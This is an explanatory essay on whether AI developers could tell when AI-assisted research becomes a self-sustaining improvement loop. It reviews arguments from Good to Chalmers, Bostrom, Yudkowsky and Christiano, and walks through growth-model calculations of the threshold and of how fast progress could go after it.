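# Why AI Developers May Not Know How Close They Are to Self-Improving AI

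## What counts as crossing into self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. As AI does more of this work, a feedback loop forms in which better AI speeds up the R&D that produces better AI. At some point, the loop alone might be strong enough to accelerate progress while human labour and computing power stay fixed. That point is the self-sustaining threshold. The people running an AI project might not be able to tell whether they were near it or past it, partly because writers on AI use the same words for several different events.

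Self-improvement can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The term suggests a program rewriting its own code, but that is mostly inaccurate. A growing share of AI labour in the organisation does not establish that gains are feeding into the next cycle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the stricter sense to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who from 2001 reserved the term for systems that get better at improving, not only at their tasks.

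### Good's argument

The idea is much older than the systems. The British statistician I. J. Good had a version of it in 1962: build a machine with the potential of an infant Newton, educate it, teach it how it was itself put together, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. At that stage, Good (1962) wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science. Three years later came the version that everyone quotes, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

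1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps hold together well enough. The last one assumes its conclusion. If a machine can design a better machine, then there can be one better machine, and perhaps that one can design another. Nothing follows about how much better each will be, or how long each will take. An explosion needs the gains to hold up from one generation to the next, and in that passage Good supplies only the adverb. (The paper's abstract stops at the third step.)

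In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument from numbered premises and named the missing one the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, the rest of the argument follows by induction. Without it, machines can keep designing better machines forever while the total improvement stays small. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent increase yields only 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good required, but there is no explosion because the total gain comes to only about 21 per cent, even if the series never ends.

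Chalmers also noted that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it holds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. Anyone who claims that AI progress is "accelerating" therefore has to choose a scale first.

Chalmers thought the thesis plausible, partly because small differences in design ability between humans seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Research usually shows diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Drug companies, for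 example, won over forty American approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

That is a good reply to anyone who expects growth through many orders of magnitude, which is the view Thorstad argues against. It is a weaker reply to someone who expects a shorter burst of growth. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, so nearly everything in his case is compatible with a period of real acceleration followed by a slowdown.

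### Bostrom's ratio and the crossover

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the same issue into a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. The equation is true by definition, so it can't settle anything, but it identifies the two quantities to examine.

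If outside engineers do all the work with constant effort, and recalcitrance is also constant, intelligence grows linearly. Suppose instead that the system does the work and effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows by a constant percentage each year if recalcitrance stays constant, and linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even though the system does all the work. The percentage growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence grows, or if effort grows faster than intelligence. Intelligence can then reach infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's version, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

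Bostrom's "crossover" is the point past which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, illustrates how far most organisations are from it. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their hours searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, Google would have to supply most of what its employees' productivity depends on.

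Crossover changes optimization power, the numerator in Bostrom's fraction, but not recalcitrance, the denominator. The guide lists the unstated assumptions that Bostrom's argument seems to require, including that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. This assumption is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis and needs support just as much.

Bostrom also classified takeoffs by length. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, and people have argued about it ever since. Because these labels describe only duration, people living through a takeoff couldn't use them to tell when the self-improvement loop became self-sustaining.

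### Four events with one name

Somebody who writes that an AI project has "crossed" into self-improvement may mean any of four things.

**AI does most of the R&D work.** This criterion is the closest to Bostrom's crossover, but whether a developer has met it depends on how the work is counted. A developer's models might write nine-tenths of the code while a few dozen people still choose which experiments are worth running. If those people are a bottleneck (an input whose shortage limits progress however plentiful the others are), the nine-tenths figure can greatly overstate how much AI has sped up the project. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process are sped up without limit and the rest are unchanged, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Thorstad gives this arithmetic for algorithms, and it also applies to any process whose steps have to wait for one another.

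**AI could do all of it at human cost.** The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this R&D automatability, meaning that AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers for the same money. Slow adoption or regulation may keep humans in the jobs, so a project can reach this point while people still do most of the work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, describes a similar threshold, the moment when AI systems outdo top human engineers at improving AI. She warns that "We could easily cross the threshold without realising" because training runs produce abilities that surprise even the developers. Her warning concerns a level of ability. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats the pace of progress as a separate question,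 asking whether it speeds up once automation is complete.

**Progress runs at some multiple of its old rate.** The acceleration multiple is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. A multiple of two or ten doesn't show what caused the speedup, though it sounds like the most concrete of the four. Developers have been adding people and chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew about two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This growth could speed up progress with hardly any help from the feedback loop. Surveys sometimes combine the multiple with the share of work that AI does. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Hastings-Woodhouse describes, defined an intelligence explosion as AI automating the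 majority of R&D and the resulting loop making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents who expect the automation but only a doubling of speed can't report that combination under this definition.

**The project passes the self-sustaining threshold.** At this point, AI systems can accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use "acceleration" in the strict sense that the percentage growth rate itself rises, and they derive a formula for when the feedback is strong enough to cause this. Human labour must stay fixed but need not be zero, so a project could pass the threshold while people still do an important part of the research. Passing it may not be permanent, because the feedback can weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger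 case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

A hypothetical project shows how far apart these can be. Its AI systems do all the research for what human staff would cost, and its models gain 30 points a year on a capability score, up from 10. So AI does most of the work, AI can do all of it at human cost, and the acceleration multiple is three. But progress would slow if staff and chips stayed fixed and each round of improvement let the AI systems do 20 per cent more research a year, while each point took 30 per cent more research than in the previous round. The pace would fall to 30 × 1.2 ÷ 1.3, or about 27.7 points a year, after one round, then to 25.6 and 23.6 after the next two.

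With the two percentages swapped, the pace rises from 32.5 to 35.2 to 38.1, which is the pattern past the threshold. Yet the day before the inputs were frozen, the two projects differed only on a measure that nobody had taken. In practice, developers don't freeze their inputs, because a developer that is ahead wants more chips.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers make one in stages, and AI helps with some stages far more than with others.

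The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network processes a huge amount of text, code and other data, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it is good at predicting what comes next. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems, fixing broken programs and doing long jobs on a computer. A grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. During and after this process, staff and sometimes outside testers run evaluations to find out what the model can do and how it might be dangerous. The developer's employees usually start using the model before the public can. A model that its developer uses but has not released is called an internal model. Release, if it happens, is the last stage, and work on a successor is normally well under way by then.

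Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product.

AI now helps at each of these stages. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs over many steps, build the training software, launch experiments and read through the results. Models also write practice problems for other models, grade the answers, and run and score many of the evaluations. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boost where checking a result takes few resources, such as getting a finished model to run faster on the same chips. They expect a smaller boost in designing new architectures (the overall plan of the network), where testing an idea takes many more. If AI agents lack the "taste" to pick good research directions,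 human judgement becomes the bottleneck. A shortage of chips for experiments could also limit progress.

The feedback loop closes when a developer uses a new model internally to help build its successor. This can begin as soon as staff can run the model, which the developer may release to the public months later or not at all.

This leaves two questions. The first is how much developers can know about how fast progress would have gone if staff and chips had stayed constant. They have the internal models, logs and accounts, but they would also need this estimate to locate the threshold. The second is what an outside analyst can know about how close any one project is, or which of two is closer. Analysts who compare projects work from released models and whatever the companies choose to publish, which is sometimes very little. Cunningham and colleagues found no available data on how much developers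 spend on running models for their own research, one of the main inputs to the self-improvement loop.

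## Growth models of the threshold

No developer will freeze its staff and chips to test the feedback loop, so researchers have to use growth models instead. These models express the strength of the loop in terms of a few quantities that a developer could, in principle, measure while it keeps hiring and buying chips. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, wants these estimates because its judgement of the risks depends partly on whether capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, are about to grow faster.

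### From the Jones model to a threshold condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In their version, technology means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

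The size of each year's improvement depends on research labour (L) and on the algorithmic efficiency that researchers have already reached (A):

improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^φ

The exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If φ is 0.4, a 1 per cent higher A makes the yearly improvement 0.4 per cent bigger, but the improvement would have to be 1 per cent bigger to keep the percentage growth rate the same. With labour fixed, the growth rate therefore falls when φ is below 1 and rises only when φ is above 1. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also put φ below 1, so on this model alone, AI research with a fixed staff would slow down.

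Cunningham and colleagues then add the loop. Higher algorithmic efficiency, together with training compute, gives more capable models, and more capable models contribute to research. A rise in A now affects the next improvement directly, as before, and also through the better models that it makes possible. The strength of that longer path is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates with the outside inputs fixed when

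direct effect of A + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on improvement) > 1

This is hard to measure because nobody knows quite how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce better algorithms. The economists therefore lump human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, and assume that every kind of effort builds on existing algorithms in the same way. The assumption is a strong one, but it lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI research would achieve. After some rearranging, the condition becomes

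return to research × research response × capability response > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The research response measures how strongly research effort rises with capability, and the capability response measures how strongly capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

The product of the three is the further improvement that a small improvement produces after one trip round the loop, as a proportion of the original. If a 1 per cent improvement produces a further 0.6 per cent, the next trip adds 0.36 per cent, and the whole series adds up to 2.5 per cent, a finite total like the one in Chalmers's example. If it produces a further 1.1 per cent, each trip adds more than the one before.

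Diminishing returns are already part of this calculation, so evidence for them doesn't settle the question. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a separate growth model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They may well be right, but the product can still exceed 1 if models improve enough with each idea and add enough to the research.

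### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use public estimates to put numbers into the condition. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the return to research equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to each triple every year, which makes the return 1. Effort triples because staff and chips are growing.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Models trained with three times as much compute tend to score roughly 7 points higher. In the units of the formula, this gives a capability response of 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more compute would.

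With those two values, the product passes 1 if one extra ECI point raises research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

No study measures that, so the economists estimate it from a longer stretch of progress. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, when studies could not establish that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card (the safety and capability report) of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent.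 At the threshold, the same 16 points would have made research about twelve times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure for staff would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because human labour is only one input. If the rest of the calibration is sound, the loop was not self-sustaining on average over those 16 points.

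But the average doesn't show the recent trend, which matters most. The economists expect the research response to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the entire fourfold gain, the average would still be 9 per cent a point, but each recent point would add about 19 per cent, which is over the threshold. The survey answer is therefore consistent with a project having crossed the threshold some time ago.

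The return to research is also less certain than a value of 1 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues took their tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study of pretraining, but they list other estimates too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly growth for pretraining at 2.5-fold for frontier-sized training runs. For all stages of training together, one estimate is 3.5-fold and another, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is tenfold. The results are quite different if everything else in the calibration stays the same:

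| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point | Product if each point adds 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.23 |

If the tenfold estimate is right, AI development has already passed the threshold. That estimate covers all of training, which is closer to what developers work on, but the compute figures for models since 2024 are unreliable. However, research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort were growing fivefold a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, each ECI point would have to add about 23 per cent.

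A more serious problem is that the ratio of growth rates equals the return to research only while algorithmic progress is steady. When progress is speeding up, the ratio is lower than the true return. A project that measured its research effort correctly and had just crossed the threshold would then seem further from it than it was.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the capability response the best measured of the three, but the measurement depends on better algorithms having the same effect as extra chips. Gundlach's group found that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, an algorithmic advance helps only if training compute grows alongside it. Freezing compute would then soon reduce the capability response to zero, however good the AI researchers were. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large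 runs because they were buying more chips every year, and they might find a different kind if chips ran short. Past data can't settle which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout.

### Loops outside the condition

Cunningham and colleagues also present a fuller version of the model, in which better AI models earn revenue that pays for more training compute, data and experiments. Progress can then accelerate even if the algorithmic loop is too weak to accelerate it alone. A developer in that position would see its models improve faster and faster, partly because of its own products. It would still be short of the self-sustaining threshold, because the acceleration would need more chips.

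Another loop arises when AI systems make inference (running a trained model) cheaper, which gives the developer more AI labour from the same chips. This strengthens the main loop and could take a project over the threshold when the main loop alone would fall short, but the effect looks weak so far. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements early, then gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars a run.

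The threshold depends only on capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities narrow, to distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI system could become very good at optimising training code while improving slowly at most other work. Algorithmic efficiency might then accelerate without any unusual change in a general score such as the ECI.

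### What a developer could find out

AI developers hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish three kinds: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how their R&D spending divides between people, data, experiments and running models, and how much AI contributes to the research, for instance its share of technical advances. The first two could come largely from a developer's existing records and accounts. With those two, a developer could estimate its return to research much better than any outsider can.

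However, a developer can't look up the research response. It would need to know how much more research its staff do with a slightly better model, with everything else the same. The economists would like a randomised trial that gives comparable teams models of different capability. They suggest a similar trial that gives teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, to see how easily one replaces the other, but admit that it would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers for their opinions on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

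If a developer spends its money where it does the most good, the share of its R&D budget spent on running AI for research shows how much the research depends on AI labour. Older data suggest that one ECI point has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. Multiplying that percentage by the budget share gives the research response, which is the percentage that one ECI point adds to research effort. If a tenth of the budget went to AI labour, the response would be only 1.5 to 3 per cent. A response of 15 per cent would require spending at least about half the budget on AI labour.

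This shortcut gives a much lower answer than the staff survey, unless AI labour already takes up a large part of R&D spending. It is also circular. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a firm's spending isn't optimal, its budget reflects what the firm believes about the value of each input. A developer that underrated its own AI systems would spend too little on them, and would then calculate from its accounts that they contributed little.

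### Why Naam's estimate is lower

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in a guest post of September 2026, estimated that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. In the three-factor condition, that corresponds to a product between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration gives about 0.6, which means the loop would need to be only 1.7 times stronger. Naam and Cunningham's group all conclude that nobody has crossed the threshold, but a factor of 1.7 is close enough to worry about, unlike a factor of 10.

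A disagreement about how much AI adds to research would be enough to explain the gap. With the other two values from the calibration unchanged, Naam's range corresponds to 1.5 to 3 per cent more research effort per ECI point. Over 16 points, that would make research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas the engineers in Anthropic's survey reported a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was too high, so their 9 per cent is closer to a ceiling on the average than to a best guess. They used the fourfold figure to test whether even a gain that large would reach the threshold, and it doesn't.

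Naam gives more weight to evidence of how AI performs on real research. OpenAI's internal figures for the first seven months of 2026 show its models succeeding without help 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, while benchmark results suggest they can handle tasks that take hours. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap widened between June and October. He also expects diminishing returns at every step of the loop, even a fully automated one. He doesn't think more agents would solve this, arguing in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more of them in parallel mostly solves problems sooner and helps much less with harder ones.

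The task data are good evidence that AI can't yet do long pieces of research alone, but they are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because the threshold doesn't require AI to work alone. A model that needs help every 15 minutes might still double a good engineer's output, or it might waste the engineer's time. OpenAI's success rates don't measure this effect on productivity. They make a fourfold gain harder to believe, but they don't establish that the loop is five or ten times too weak. Naam himself says that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

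### How sure a developer could be

Suppose a developer has measured the three factors and estimates their product at 0.6. It knows each one to within a factor of 1.5, meaning there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. The errors are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal bell curve.

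Each factor then has a standard deviation of ln 1.5, or 0.405, on a log scale. Three independent errors combine to √3 × 0.405, or 0.70, which is about a factor of two in the product. The distance from 0.6 to the threshold is ln(1 ÷ 0.6), or 0.51, which is 0.73 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 23 per cent chance that the developer has already crossed the threshold, even though its best estimate puts it well short.

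With errors of this size, the estimate would have to reach about 3.2 before the developer could be 95 per cent sure that it had crossed the threshold, and fall below about 0.32 before it could be equally sure that it hadn't. A project could spend years between those values. If the three errors all went in the same direction, the 23 per cent would rise to about 34 per cent. Narrowing each error to a factor of 1.2 would instead reduce the 23 per cent to about 5 per cent.

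These inputs are made up, but a factor of 1.5 is not especially pessimistic, since the published growth rates for algorithmic efficiency alone put the return to research anywhere from 0.83 to 2.1. The starting estimate matters even more than the errors. With the same errors around Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of having crossed the threshold is about 1 per cent or less. Most of the practical disagreement is therefore about how much AI adds to research, which is also the factor developers can measure least directly.

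### Burtsev's delay model

Perhaps a developer could skip the estimates and just wait for progress to take off. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why this might not work. His threshold is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here R is the reproduction number (not research effort), which compares how much an improvement helps further research with how much harder research has become. The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI would raise later research productivity if the developer could use everything the AI produced. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. Hardening, σ, is how quickly further improvement gets harder as capability rises. Small improvements grow from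 one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Burtsev notes that this condition is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived.

One of Burtsev's scenarios starts with a gain of 3, hardening of 2 and closure of 0.5, which gives an R of 0.75. If the developer reorganised its testing and review so that 80 per cent of the potential gain got through, R would rise to 1.2. The project would have crossed the threshold without a better model, and capability evaluations would not have shown the change.

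What sets this model apart is the delay, τ, between an improvement and its return as faster research. Burtsev follows a small lead over the path that the project would otherwise have taken:

change in lead per year = −vσ × (lead now) + vχa × (lead τ years ago)

The baseline rate of progress is v. The lead shrinks because a project that is further ahead faces harder problems, and it grows because the improvements of τ years ago are now helping with the research. Near the threshold, the lead grows at a yearly rate of approximately

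vσ × (R − 1) ÷ (1 + vσ × R × τ)

Suppose that vσ, the baseline rate times hardening, is 0.5 a year. Without feedback, a lead would then halve in about 17 months. Suppose also that the delay is half a year, the value Burtsev uses in his main scenarios. With R at 1.1, the growth rate is 0.05 ÷ 1.275, or about 3.9 per cent a year, and a lead takes about 18 years to double. With R at 1.5, the growth rate is 0.25 ÷ 1.375, or about 18 per cent a year, and doubling takes about 4 years.

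If R is 0.9, just below the threshold, a project's lead shrinks by about 4 per cent a year, and if R is 1.1, it grows by about 4 per cent. Two projects that start with equal leads but are on opposite sides of the threshold would therefore differ by only about 8 per cent after a year.

If outside inputs stay constant, the pace of progress rises at the same rate as the lead. If a project at 1.1 gained 15 points on a capability score this year, its pace a year from now would be about 15.6 points per year. Nobody could distinguish that increase from ordinary variation between models, especially while the company's stock of chips was tripling.

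The delay is a minor reason for the slow start. Without it, the lead at R = 1.1 would still take about 14 years to double, because R is so close to 1. Delay matters more when research is moving very fast, because the lead's growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, however high the baseline rate of research. At R = 1.5, with a half-year delay, the shortest possible doubling time is about 10 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this delay the "generation time" and treats it as a neglected parameter with a pivotal effect on any intelligence explosion.

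### Is fast progress evidence of the crossing?

Burtsev concludes that rapid capability growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that a project has crossed the threshold. It is not sufficient because more chips or staff can speed up progress by raising the baseline rate, which multiplies the feedback and the hardening equally and so cancels out of R. In one of his scenarios, feedback brings the capability level he labels artificial general intelligence forward by 2.7 years out of 24, even though R never reaches 1. Rapid growth is not necessary because a project that has just crossed the threshold gains little from crossing it at first.

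The model is simple, and it is fair to ask how much of this depends on the simplifications.

In practice, compute and R are probably not independent. Burtsev says that more chips could raise the recursive gain, let more improvements through or shorten the development cycle. A developer that bought many more chips might therefore speed up and cross the threshold at about the same time. Fast progress would then be somewhat better evidence that the developer had crossed it, but not proof, because the chips would have sped up progress anyway.

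The doubling times have a different weakness, which is that Burtsev's formula assumes the gain, the closure and the hardening change slowly compared with the lead. That can't be right when the lead takes 18 years to double and a new model arrives every few months. R would have changed long before then, perhaps falling back below 1 if the easy improvements ran out. I would read the 18 years as a measure of how weak the feedback is just after R passes 1, rather than as a forecast.

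A sudden crossing would be easier to see. If a new model took R from 0.9 to 2 in one step, a lead would double in about two years. The claim that fast progress is not necessary is therefore weaker if R jumps past 1 than if it rises gradually.

Nobody has measured the gain, the closure or the hardening. Burtsev picked values to show different kinds of behaviour, so his dates aren't predictions. But the slow start doesn't depend much on those choices. If vσ were ten times higher, at 5 a year, a lead with R at 1.1 would still take about 5 years to double. With a half-year delay, no baseline rate could bring the doubling time below 3.6 years.

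*Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports METR's finding that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Critics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster. The doubled pace alone doesn't show whether the company is above or below the threshold.

Burtsev would instead look at whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next, by comparing several development cycles. With half-year cycles, a developer would get two measurements a year.

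## How fast progress could go after the threshold

How much warning AI developers get depends on what happens after they cross the threshold. Two measurements a year would be plenty if progress took a decade to speed up, but nearly useless if it took eight months. Progress might jump within weeks, accelerate for years, or speed up briefly and then slow again. Which of these happens depends on how quickly research gets harder and on whether something other than research labour, such as chips or time, runs short first.

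### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on jumps

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a jump, first in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and then in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI system gains for the next round when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking. He argued in the debate that such a loop should either stall or accelerate sharply, because only a very precise rate of diminishing returns would produce steady growth that people could keep up with.

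Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are roughly three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar design, and ordinary natural selection produced the difference in a few million years. Yet only humans build spacecraft. He infers that the returns on improving a brain did not diminish sharply over that range, so an AI system might cross a similar range quickly.

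The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so large, easy gains in that ability were still available. AI developers have been trying to make useful systems all along, and they take easy gains as soon as they find them. This is a good reply, and the comparison also gives little evidence about how much research effort each improvement takes, which a developer would need to know.

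Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of the others. He argued that progress in most industries comes from many small innovations, which different people make in different places and then copy or buy from one another. No single team has enough of them to get far ahead. On this view, AI improves the same way, and its developers would see their rivals improving alongside them.

Small innovations could still add up to an explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that ordinary improvements alone could cause one if they feed back into research. Hanson's better point is that innovations are scattered across many projects, but that may change once AI does the research. Eth and Davidson expect that within a few years, a company with enough chips to train a frontier model could use them to run many millions of copies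 of it. Those copies would give the company the research capacity of a whole industry.

Christiano expects change to be continuous but fast. He argues that before anyone has an AI system that transforms the economy, people will have slightly worse systems that are already speeding up growth. He therefore forecasts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a "slow takeoff", but it would still be faster than anything in economic history, since output now takes decades to double. The same pattern could hold inside AI research. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes early systems speeding up the work a little and later ones doing nearly all of it, so the late stages take much less time than the early ones would suggest.

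Developers can't count on research speeding up smoothly, even if AI's abilities improve smoothly. If 5 per cent of the steps still depend on people, research can go at most 20 times faster. At 1 per cent the limit is 100 times, and at zero this limit disappears. The last few percentage points of automation could therefore speed up research more than all the earlier ones. Moving staff to the steps AI can't do would bring more of the speedup before full automation, but only if extra people make those steps go faster.

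### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson try to replace these intuitions with a measurement. They suppose that AI systems can do all AI R&D and that the stock of hardware stops growing. Progress then has to come from software, which for them includes training methods, data and the tools around a model as well as its architecture. They ask whether software progress would speed up or fizzle out, and they express the answer in one number, r. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research that anyone has done so far:

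software = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r

If r is 2, doubling the total amount of research doubles the quality of software twice, making it four times as good. If r is 0.5, doubling the research makes software only about 1.4 times as good.

In the threshold condition of Cunningham and colleagues, r corresponds to the return to research. Once AI does all the work, doubling software lets the same chips do twice as much research, so the other two factors in the condition multiply to 1. The project is then past the self-sustaining threshold if r is above 1.

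The value of r also determines how long each doubling takes:

1. To double software, cumulative research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI workforce can do research twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

With r at 1, the extra difficulty and the extra labour cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time.

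Eth and Davidson estimate r from the record of human research. Their most relevant case is Epoch AI's study of image recognition from 2012 to 2022, which measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

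These figures leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also leave out most gains in what models can do, as opposed to how efficiently they do it. Eth and Davidson think that correcting for each omission might as much as double r, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips grew throughout the period the estimates cover and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware, at 30 to 60 per cent.

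The adjustments are large and mostly guesswork, and a count of authors is a crude measure of research effort. Even if the final range is right, the threshold falls in the middle of it, so the true value could be on either side.

### What the builders would see at first

Suppose a developer has just automated all of its research, its stock of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling of its software takes four months. The table shows how many months after full automation each later point comes.

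| Doublings of software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 8 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 29 | 20 | 16 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 98 | 40 | 25 | 10.7 |

In the project with r at 1.2, above the threshold, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last. In the project with r at 0.8, below the threshold, each takes 119 per cent as long. The two projects reach their second doubling only about five weeks apart, but they reach their tenth six years apart.

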